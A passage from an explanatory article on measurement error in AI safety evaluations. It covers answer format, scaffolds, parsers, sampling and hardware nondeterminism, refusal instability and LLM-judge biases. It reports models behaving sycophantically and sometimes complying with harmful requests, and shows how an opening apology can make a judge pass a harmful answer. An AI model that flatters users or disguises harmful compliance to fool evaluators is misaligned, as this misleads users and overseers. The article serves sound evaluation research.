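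The experiment has 220 items: 60 from BBQ, 30 from TruthfulQA, 70 from a test of sycophancy (agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it), and two sets of controls. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered each item in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They answered each form once directly and once through a chain of calls that always included the full question, for a total of 4,400 responses. A fixed rule graded the multiple-choice answers, and a judge graded the open-ended ones.

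| Items | Multiple choice, % safe or correct | Open question, % safe or correct | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Control: facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| Control: MMLU, an academic knowledge test | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

In a forum post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported a BBQ multiple-choice score of 83.0%, which was 16.2 points below the open-question score. The revised paper reports 94.3%, with 34 of 600 multiple-choice responses failing, against 5 of 600 open ones. This correction of 11.3 points is more than twice as large as the remaining gap. The open-question score and the other four rows are the same in both versions.

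Gringras preregistered the larger study of six models that includes the format experiment, filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The forum post also describes the format experiment itself as preregistered, but in the paper Gringras classes it as exploratory, with a design frozen before data collection.

The controls provide good evidence that the judge was not simply more lenient than the fixed rule about everything. A judge that passed nearly every answer should have raised the open scores on MMLU, but they fell for every model. The scores on facts about AI barely moved.

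This is weaker evidence against the possibility that the judge is lenient about sycophancy in particular, because the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark. The result for facts about AI comes from only ten items, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to +15 points. MMLU is also an awkward control because some of its questions make little sense without the answer options. When Gringras removed three items whose wording refers to the options, the drop in the direct calls shrank from 8.8 points to 6.0. A language model audited 30 of the open BBQ responses and found none that the judge had passed too easily, but Gringras acknowledges that blind regrading by humans would be a stronger check.

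If the sycophancy gap is real, one plausible cause is that the multiple-choice version prints the agreeable answer next to the independent one. The size of the gap varies a good deal between models:

| Model | Sycophancy, multiple choice, % | Sycophancy, open question, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
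| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 |

Higher scores are better, so GPT-5.2 ranks first in one format and Opus in the other. Mistral and DeepSeek also swap places. A company that wanted the least sycophantic model would choose a different model depending on which format's scores it saw.

Gringras declares a conflict of interest that bears on this ranking. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the evaluated models, did most of the work of building the test software, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items. Small decisions about prompts or parsing could have favoured Opus without anyone noticing. Gringras asks for a replication with software built with a different model. The conflict makes Opus's lead in the open format less reliable, but the format effect doesn't depend on Opus, since the other four models still gain about 16 points on sycophancy and 5 on BBQ.

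### Options that got lost on the way

The format experiment followed from an unexplained result in the larger study, in which Gringras tested whether models become less safe inside a scaffold, which is software that organises a model's work into several calls. In one scaffold, map-reduce, the model splits a task into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a last call. Across four benchmarks, the share of safe responses fell from 75.9% with direct questions to 68.6% with map-reduce. The two other scaffolds each lowered it by less than one percentage point.

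Gringras recorded the text that reached each call and found that most calls answering the sub-questions did not receive the multiple-choice options. Option labels appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions. Only the last call received the options again. The missing options are another possible explanation for the result, which had looked like evidence that delegating work in pieces weakens a model's safety training.

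To find out how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every sub-question and ran 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

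Together, the five models lost 173 safe responses under map-reduce and regained 103 of them when the prompts included the options. Opus recovered almost completely, but GPT-5.2 recovered less than half of its loss and Llama none. The new prompts also told the model to take the options into account, so the recovery may not be due to the options alone. Gringras therefore overstated the result in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* by concluding that "The scaffold finding was actually a format finding." In the revised paper, Gringras claims only that lost options are a plausible explanation for part of the decline.

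### Parser faults and unreadable answers

Parser failures are hard to detect from scores alone. While testing agent frameworks made by other developers, Gringras found a 48-point gap on the questions about AI. A faulty search pattern in the answer extractor had caused the entire gap. The scores looked ordinary enough to publish, and Gringras discovered the fault only by reading the raw responses alongside their scores. In the same tests, a missing formatting step had reduced another score to 0%.

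A parser can also produce misleading results when it works as intended. An earlier version of the paper detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. Gringras later replaced the phrase search with a judge and compared five secondary findings under both methods. The phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. In one case, it showed a drop of 14.2 points for DeepSeek, while the judge showed a rise of 3.6. Much of the error occurred because the phrase search misclassified long explanations as partial compliance.

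Sometimes the extraction rule finds no answer in a response. As with the NA cases in the agent exercise, the score then depends on whether the evaluator counts these responses. For Gemini 3 Pro, 1.0% of the multiple-choice responses were unreadable with direct questions, and 3.4% were unreadable with ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with tool calls. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if unreadable responses count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are left out. The first figure suits someone deploying the whole system, where an unusable answer is a failure, while the second is closer to a measure of the model itself.

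### Older and newer models

Sclar and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) that formatting alone could change a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. People still quote this figure, but it describes the models of that time. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond with several prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That six-point difference is about 12 of the 198 questions. It is not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. The newsletter post reporting these results concludes that prompts typically matter little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks. The results cover one model on a knowledge test, so they don't settle whether the same is true of safety tests.

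Wording still matters when it changes what the model has to do. Gringras gave six models 300 BBQ items through four-call chains that differed only in their instructions. With minimal instructions, accuracy stayed within 4 points of its level when the question was asked directly. With instructions to review the answer aggressively for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. These instructions made the models answer "unknown" more often on the many items whose passage plainly states the answer, from 9.4% to 31.6% of responses. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, by up to 18.7 points.

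An agent's prompt is one part of its scaffold, which also determines which tools the model can use. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model.

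## Random sampling and arithmetic differences between repeated runs

A score can change between runs even when the model, prompt and settings stay the same. Software usually picks each token of an answer partly at random, and the arithmetic behind the token probabilities can give slightly different results each time.

### Temperature and repeated draws

A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and software converts the logits into probabilities. It divides each logit by the temperature T, raises e to the result, and scales the values so that they add up to 1:

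probability of token i = exp(logit i / T) / sum of exp(logit j / T) over all tokens j

Suppose a reply can begin only with "I", which leads to "I can't help with that", or with "Sure", and their logits are 2 and 1. The probability of "I" is 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.3. Logits can't be divided by a temperature of zero, so at that setting software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

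Now suppose that a model refuses a certain harmful request half the time. This is what an evaluator would see:

| Draws | Chance that all are refusals | Chance of at least one harmful answer | Standard deviation of the observed refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50 points |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 29 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 16 points |

If a model refuses a request 50% of the time, a single draw gives a clear verdict, but a rerun contradicts it half the time. Taking the majority of three draws doesn't help, because the majority is equally likely to go either way. It does help when the model refuses 90% of the time, since the majority of three is then a refusal 97% of the time. With ten draws of the 50% item, the number of refusals falls between three and seven about 89% of the time, so the evaluator can at least see that the model is inconsistent. But five refusals out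 of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

### How rounding changes an answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so identical runs ought to give identical answers. They often don't, because computers round numbers. Around 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect and the order of the steps matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

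(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Models usually run in 16-bit formats, which round more coarsely. In the common BF16 format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is large enough that the total rounds up to 1.008. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each result rounds back down to 1.

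A model's logits come from long sums, and the order of the additions depends on how the hardware divides the work. A server processes several requests together as a batch. Each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can do whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and add up the subtotals. Using four GPUs instead of two also divides the sums differently. A different type of GPU may use different routines, and its multiplication units may round differently.

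Yuan and colleagues partly attribute the differences between runs to parallel threads, which can finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, disputes this. The same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical results every time, and the operations that generate text don't depend on which core finishes first. The post instead attributes the differences to batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. An evaluator who sends questions to a commercial service can't see or control the batch size. The disagreement doesn't affect Yuan and colleagues' measurements, because they varied the batch size and hardware on purpose.

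These rounding differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" was more probable than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%) but slightly less probable in another (46.64% to 46.65%). Each token depends on the earlier ones, so the answers can diverge completely from that point.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

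Longer answers are more likely to diverge. If each token has a probability p of changing, an answer of L tokens diverges with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. For p = 0.3%, the probability is 26% for an answer of 100 tokens and 95% for one of 1,000. The risk is therefore highest for reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens before they answer.

### One test in twelve runtime settings

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four small models at temperature zero in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 or 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the settings, in percentage points, for AIME 2024 (30 problems from a mathematics competition) and MATH500 (500 problems). The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models.

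| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, 32-bit | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The abstract describes the largest effects as a 9% variation in accuracy and a 9,000-token difference in answer length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the gaps between the most extreme settings were larger.

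The 9-point figure is due as much to AIME's small size as to the arithmetic. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. For comparison, the share of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. It is surprising, though, that chance variation of this size appeared at temperature zero. On MATH500, the text of the same model's answer differed in at least one setting for 99.6% of the problems, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one point. Most changes in the text don't change whether the answer is right, and those that do partly cancel out.

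*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found similar differences in a safety test. Across repeated runs of harmful requests with greedy decoding, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical, depending on the model, and 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped. The flips nearly cancelled out, but the overall measure of harm still moved by 0.01 to 0.06, and a shift at the top of that range could change the result of a close comparison.

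### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who reports a single greedy run. It makes rounding errors much smaller but roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Their alternative, LayerCast, uses less memory because it stores most of the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation.

Batch-invariant computation instead adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For example, it might always split a sum of 1,000 terms into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even when a different split would keep more cores busy. With this method, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical.

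Batch-invariant software runs more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program that runs models on a server, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At the time, the mode gave repeatable results on one or two GPUs but not on more.

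The slower routines that make output repeatable are harder to justify on a busy commercial server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request out of 11 needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use these routines, and throughput fell by 56%. It proposes instead generating text at full speed, checking it against a repeatable calculation and redoing any part that differs. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the work further by checking only the tokens whose leading candidates are nearly tied.

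A batch-invariant model can still give different answers on another type of GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues extended the idea to different hardware in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (September 2026). Their software, ReproFuse, sets the order of additions from the dimensions of the calculation alone, and avoids the GPU's specialised multiplication units because their rounding differs between generations. They tested three small models on four benchmarks and three types of GPU. Without a fix, between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the test, produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%, and ReproFuse reduced it to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

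In the remaining test, the output for one problem still diverged, although its final answer didn't change. ReproFuse controls the linear layers, which do most of the computation, but not the attention step, where this difference began. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

Cooper and colleagues also found that a change in the prompt can look like a hardware fault. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompt changed when their tests ran past midnight. This alone caused apparent divergence between GPUs on up to 37.6% of the problems. Evaluators measuring repeatability should therefore compare the exact text the model received in each run.

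### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often such variation changes whether a model refuses a request. The study first appeared in December 2025, and its figures differ slightly between versions; those given here are from the version dated 15 October 2026. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, producing 70,080 responses in all. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

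Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. These percentages can't be compared with a verdict-flip rate between two runs, because a request counts even if only one of its 20 responses is labeled differently. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, two responses differ in about 10% of cases, but 20 responses include at least one compliance in 64% of cases.

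Larsen also asked how often one response matches the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in this analysis, a single response matched the majority of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. Three responses raised this to 95.1% and ten to 97.8%. Most evaluators use one temperature, so the results at each temperature are more useful:

| Temperature | Requests with more than one label across five seeds, average of four models | One response matches the majority of five, Llama 3.1 8B | Majority of three matches the majority of five, Llama 3.1 8B |
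|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

In the conclusion, Larsen recommends at least three responses per request. The abstract of the same version recommends one response at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten if the evaluator mixes temperatures.

The agreement figures are probably too high, because Larsen drew the small samples from the same responses that determined the majority. If a model refuses a request half the time, one of five responses matches the majority of those five 69% of the time on average, but a new response would match it only 50% of the time. For such a request, the majority label, which Larsen calls "ground truth", depends largely on which seeds the evaluator picked.

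Some of the variation also comes from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same text with all five seeds for 154 requests, but for nine of those requests the judge labelled the identical texts inconsistently. When Larsen reduced the three labels to two by counting partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted material were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels matched, while no request about self-harm had so few matching labels. Larsen categorized the requests by keyword, so the boundaries are rough.

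### When the refusal rate is the result

Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. Such contradictions are much more likely for a single request than for the whole set. If one response per request gives the wrong label for 7.5% of 876 requests, and the errors are independent, the overall refusal rate has a standard deviation of less than one point, so two evaluators would rarely differ by more than three points. Averaging over many items or many runs removes most of this noise. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with random sampling, the AIME score of the model with the 9-point result varied by 1.7 points across settings when averaged over 16 runs, and by 0.4 points when averaged over 64.

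Averaging over more draws gives a more precise estimate of how often a model refuses, but it doesn't make the model consistent. If a model refuses a request half the time, the estimate gets closer to 50%, which correctly describes the model. Larsen found at least one compliant response for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. In half of those cases, a user would need about two attempts or fewer, on average, to get a harmful answer. A majority vote would record many of the 454 cases as safe.

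Greedy decoding hides this kind of behaviour. The model that begins with "I" 73% of the time at temperature 1 begins with "I" every time at temperature zero, so a greedy test finds no harmful answers. Users who run it at temperature 1 would get "Sure" in 27% of attempts. Repeating a test at temperature 1 with the same seed also hides the variation, because a fully repeatable system returns the same draw each time.

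An evaluator can use repeatable arithmetic without making this mistake. SGLang's repeatable mode accepts a separate seed for each request, so an evaluator can draw 100 different answers and reproduce every one later. The evaluator can then change a parser or a template and know that any difference in the score comes from that change.

*V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, runs each task four times and warns that four runs without a failure don't prove that an agent is always safe. An agent that fails 20% of the time would pass all four runs 41% of the time. The benchmark therefore also reports the share of tasks with at least one failure in one, two, three or four runs. A task with one failure out of four counts as 0.25 for one run, 0.5 for two runs and 1 for four.

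When a request counts as a failure if any of many attempts fails, the scorer's mistakes accumulate too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. The share of requests with at least one successful answer was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of three scoring methods was used. A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would flag 63% of requests after 100 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

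## Language-model judges and safety classifiers

If an evaluator rescores a model's saved responses, any change in the result comes from the scoring. Larsen saw this on a small scale when a judge gave different labels to identical texts.

Most of these scorers are either judges or *safety classifiers*. A judge receives its criteria in a prompt, so an evaluator can change what counts as unsafe by rewriting a few lines. A safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, learns its criteria in training. Biskupski and Kleber gave their own criteria to four such classifiers and to one model trained as a judge. All five did worse on average than Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model with a simple prompt. However, one of the classifiers, Granite 3 Guardian, beat Qwen in four of the six harm categories that its training covered.

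### Scoring the same responses again

Japan's AI safety institute publishes aisev, an open-source package for safety evaluations that uses a language-model judge. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that the package calls its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applies its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on items near the boundary between pass and fail disagreed up to about 50% of the time. That is about as high as disagreement can go with two possible verdicts, so the least consistent of these items passed or failed nearly at random.

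Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but didn't end them. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Even with greedy decoding, one or two of seven borderline items received different verdicts. Rounding differences on the provider's servers are a likely cause. Tamba adds that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting, so evaluators who use them as judges can't set it to zero.

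Biskupski and Kleber's results look very different. They combined 12 models with three prompts and had each combination judge 534 items five times at temperature zero. The lowest agreement for any combination was 95.54%. If that figure is the share of items on which all five runs agreed, the verdict changed between runs on about 24 items. If it is the average agreement between pairs of runs, the verdict changed on between 40 and 60 items.

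The choice of items can explain why the two studies differ. Tamba's figure of one or two in seven describes borderline items, while Biskupski and Kleber used whole datasets. Suppose that 5% of the responses in a test are borderline, and that a rerun changes the verdict on 20% of those and on no others. The judge then agrees with its earlier verdicts on 80% of the borderline responses and on 99% of the whole test. Tamba's seven items are too few to show how common borderline responses are.

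Biskupski and Kleber also discarded the weaker judges before measuring stability. Of 37 models, they kept those that returned readable verdicts and matched the human labels well. A judge that labels nearly every response in a dataset correctly probably gives few borderline verdicts. Among the remaining judges, GPT-4o was the most accurate but less repeatable than the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, so repeatability is a poor basis for choosing a judge.

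*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two judges from the Qwen family, which compared pairs of answers on an easy and a hard set of items at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. A measure of instability within pairs was between 0.12 and 0.16 on the easy set and between 0.38 and 0.42 on the hard set. Within either set, changing the temperature moved a judge's figure by no more than 0.01.

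Changes in individual verdicts often cancel out in the average. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 judges pick the safer response in each of 2,303 pairs, and repeated the test at temperature zero. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes, GPT-4o changed 3.1% and Mixtral 8x7B changed none. The win rates calculated from those votes moved by at most 0.6 points. A vote can change because the judge gives the two responses almost the same probability of being safer, in which case the instability indicates that the judge has no real preference.

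Temperature matters more for numeric scores. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026) note in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* that researchers most often run judges at a fixed temperature of 0.1 or 1.0. Repeated scores can vary much more at the higher setting. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

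The rank correlation between the average scores and the true levels of sycophancy stayed near 0.88 throughout. But the responses were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels, and each average used five scores. Random variation in scores matters more with a fixed pass mark. If a response's long-run average is one point above the mark, a single score at temperature 1 would fall below it about 16% of the time, and the average of five scores would do so about 1% of the time.

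### Apologies, order and length

The same response can also get a different verdict when its appearance changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this in two ways. First, they had the judge compare a response with a copy that had one superficial addition, such as an opening apology, so the right answer was always a tie. Second, they made the same addition to every response from one model and measured how much that model's win rate against another model changed.

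The apology was "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", and the original answer followed in full. They also swapped the order in which the judge saw the two responses. The table gives results in percentage points for six of the 11 judges. A positive number means the judge preferred the response with the apology or the response it saw first.

| Judge | Apology, identical responses | Apology, change in win rate | Order, identical responses | Order, change in win rate |
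|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | +5 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 0 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −11 | −29 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +64 | +4 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | +13 |

The first column exaggerates the problem because the two responses differed only in the apology. The second is closer to real use, where one response is often clearly safer than the other. Even there, a model could gain 15 points by apologising before giving the same harmful answer. Models differ in how often they apologise, so a judge with this bias could rank them by that instead of by safety. The direction of the effect also depends on the judge, since the same apology helps a model with GPT-4 Turbo but hurts it with Command R.

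An evaluator can largely remove the effect of order by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they tested the other changes. The effect of apologies has no equally simple remedy, because apologies are part of the response. A genuine refusal often consists of little else, so deleting them would also delete evidence that the model refused.

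Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had Command R lengthen responses without changing their meaning, and no model's win rate moved by more than about two points. When the two responses were otherwise identical, several judges preferred the shorter one. Earlier studies had found that judges favour long answers, but those answers may also have contained more information. An invented citation lowered win rates by up to eight points, and a friendly closing offer of further help made almost no difference.

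These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. In the experiment, the judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, but those with higher agreement weren't reliably less sensitive to superficial changes. Agreement with human labels is therefore not enough to show that a judge ignores such changes. If most of the safe responses in a labelled set begin with an apology, a judge that checks only for apologies will agree with the annotators but will wrongly pass a model that apologises and then complies with a harmful request.

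Shortening a response before the judge receives it can change the score for the same reason. If a response opens with an apology and general warnings, and the harmful instructions begin after 600 words, a judge given the first 500 words will receive only text that reads as a refusal. Cutting can also make a safe response look unsafe, for instance if the response sets out a false claim in detail and rebuts it at the end. The size and direction of the error depend on how each model arranges its answers, so a fixed limit can affect two models' scores differently. If an evaluator has to cut responses, the number affected for each model would indicate how serious the risk is.

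### Layout, missing verdicts and the judge's prompt

Software has to extract the judge's verdict from its output, just as it extracts the evaluated model's answer. Biskupski and Kleber asked for verdicts in JSON, a structured text format. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out a closing bracket or put unnecessary spaces in the field names or verdicts, so the researchers had to make their parser more tolerant. On one dataset, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, models with up to 32 billion parameters commonly formatted only 74% to 85% of their outputs correctly. Some judges also answered "somewhat similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" or "not similar".

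Other verdicts were missing because Llama 3.3 70B and a few other judges sometimes refused to assess harmful text. Content filters also blocked so many requests that Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini models. Such missing verdicts are unlikely to be random. If 20 of 100 responses are harmful, and a judge refuses to assess ten of those 20 but scores everything else correctly, an evaluator who leaves out the missing verdicts will report that 10 of 90 responses, or 11%, are harmful instead of 20%.

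Whitespace can change the responses themselves, which makes its effect on judges harder to study. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that mishandling whitespace tokens in a safety test could reduce the measured success rate by 28%. Many of these characters disappear when software converts tokens back into text, so a person reading the responses wouldn't notice the fault. Because the fault arose before scoring, an evaluator testing whether a judge is sensitive to layout has to alter saved responses rather than generate new ones.

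The wording of the judge's prompt is easier to isolate. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 3,808 tasks in which a model had to call software tools with the right inputs and in the right order. These tasks measure correctness, not safety, but a program can work out the proper score. The judges gave 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria. A judge's alignment is 100% minus the average distance between its scores and the program's.

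With Qwen3-32B judging Llama-3.3-70B, asking for a separate score on each criterion improved alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. With a second pair of models, it improved alignment by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but reduced it by 0.8 points on hard tasks. An evaluator who had tested only the first pair would have been too confident in recommending separate scores.

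A single default in the prompt had an uneven effect. When judges had no reference answer, the prompt told them to start from full marks. Verma and colleagues changed the starting score to 0.5 and measured alignment on hard tasks again:

| Evaluated model | Start from 1, % aligned | Start from 0.5, % aligned | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 70.6 | 76.2 | +5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2 | 81.3 | +4.1 |
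| GPT-5.4 | 79.5 | 80.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.4 | 82.4 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.3 | 84.7 | +0.4 |

With the original default prompt, the two weakest models received too much credit for incorrect work. Scores from that prompt would understate the gap between weak and strong models, even though the prompt was the same for every model.

Reference answers didn't always help either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average alignment was 3.9 points lower when it was given the correct solution. Verma and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the judge penalises a valid solution for differing from the reference. But when they replaced the reference with one from an unrelated task, Gemini's alignment on medium and hard tasks stayed exactly the same. A judge that relied heavily on the reference's content should have done much worse, so the result better fits the idea that having any reference made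 this judge harsher.

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 changed alignment by at most 0.6 points, and turning step-by-step reasoning on or off changed it by at most 0.3. Both figures are averages over thousands of tasks, so individual scores may have changed more.

An evaluator can test a judge for such weaknesses before relying on it. In February 2026, the American research institute RAND released a tool for this, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The tool tests the model and its scoring rubric together. It generates sets of test cases and runs them on the judge, focusing on responses whose ambiguity or nuance could make grading unreliable. The evaluator can configure the tests for any benchmark.

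A useful set of tests would include changes that should not affect the judge's verdict and changes that should reverse it. For example, adding blank lines to a refusal shouldn't make it unsafe, but replacing the refusal with the requested instructions should. A judge that calls everything safe would pass every test of the first kind, so those tests are of little use without the second kind. Dev and colleagues argue that evaluators need reliable graders more than complicated ones, because recent studies found that a simple judge with a rubric did at least as well as more complex methods.

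### Replacing the judge

Two capable judges given the same prompt can still disagree often. In Verma and colleagues' experiment, pairs of judges with access to the reference answer gave the same score on 79.1% of criteria, with an average kappa of 0.42. QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B agreed most often, on 89.4% of criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agreed least often, on 70.4%. Nearly all the disagreements involved the middle score of 0.5, so part of the difficulty was deciding what deserves partial credit.

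Without the reference answer, average agreement rose to 92.6%. The prompt had told all six judges to start from full marks, and they mostly kept their scores there, so the rise wasn't a sign of better judging.

The choice of scorer can affect a score more than the choice of model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the average success rate across eight methods and three models was 68.3%, 20.0% or 26.8%, depending on which of three scorers the researchers used. No human labels were available to show which figure was most accurate, and the scorers may not all have been applied to the same responses.

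### A scorer that changed without notice

A scorer sometimes changes without evaluators knowing it. Google's Perspective API is an online service that estimates how likely a comment is to seem toxic, and researchers have used it widely to score language models. Its maintainers retrained it from time to time. As of 2023, they didn't announce every update, and users couldn't call an earlier version.

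Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old text with the same service. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model continues them in a toxic way. Based on the scores published in 2020, 21,744 of the openings counted as toxic. When rescored in February 2023, only 11,676 did, a fall of 46%.

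Some of the changes were clear improvements. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. But even when the scorer improves, old and new results can't be compared. A model tested in 2023 would look less toxic than one tested in 2020 even if both had written the same sentences.

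This affected the public HELM benchmark, which had scored each model around the time it joined. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored responses of all 37 models. The table shows the share of responses that counted as toxic for four of them:

| Model | Published share | Rescored share | Published rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
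| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| Microsoft TNLG v2 7B | 0.096 | 0.096 | 30 | 32 |
| Anthropic v4-s3 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |

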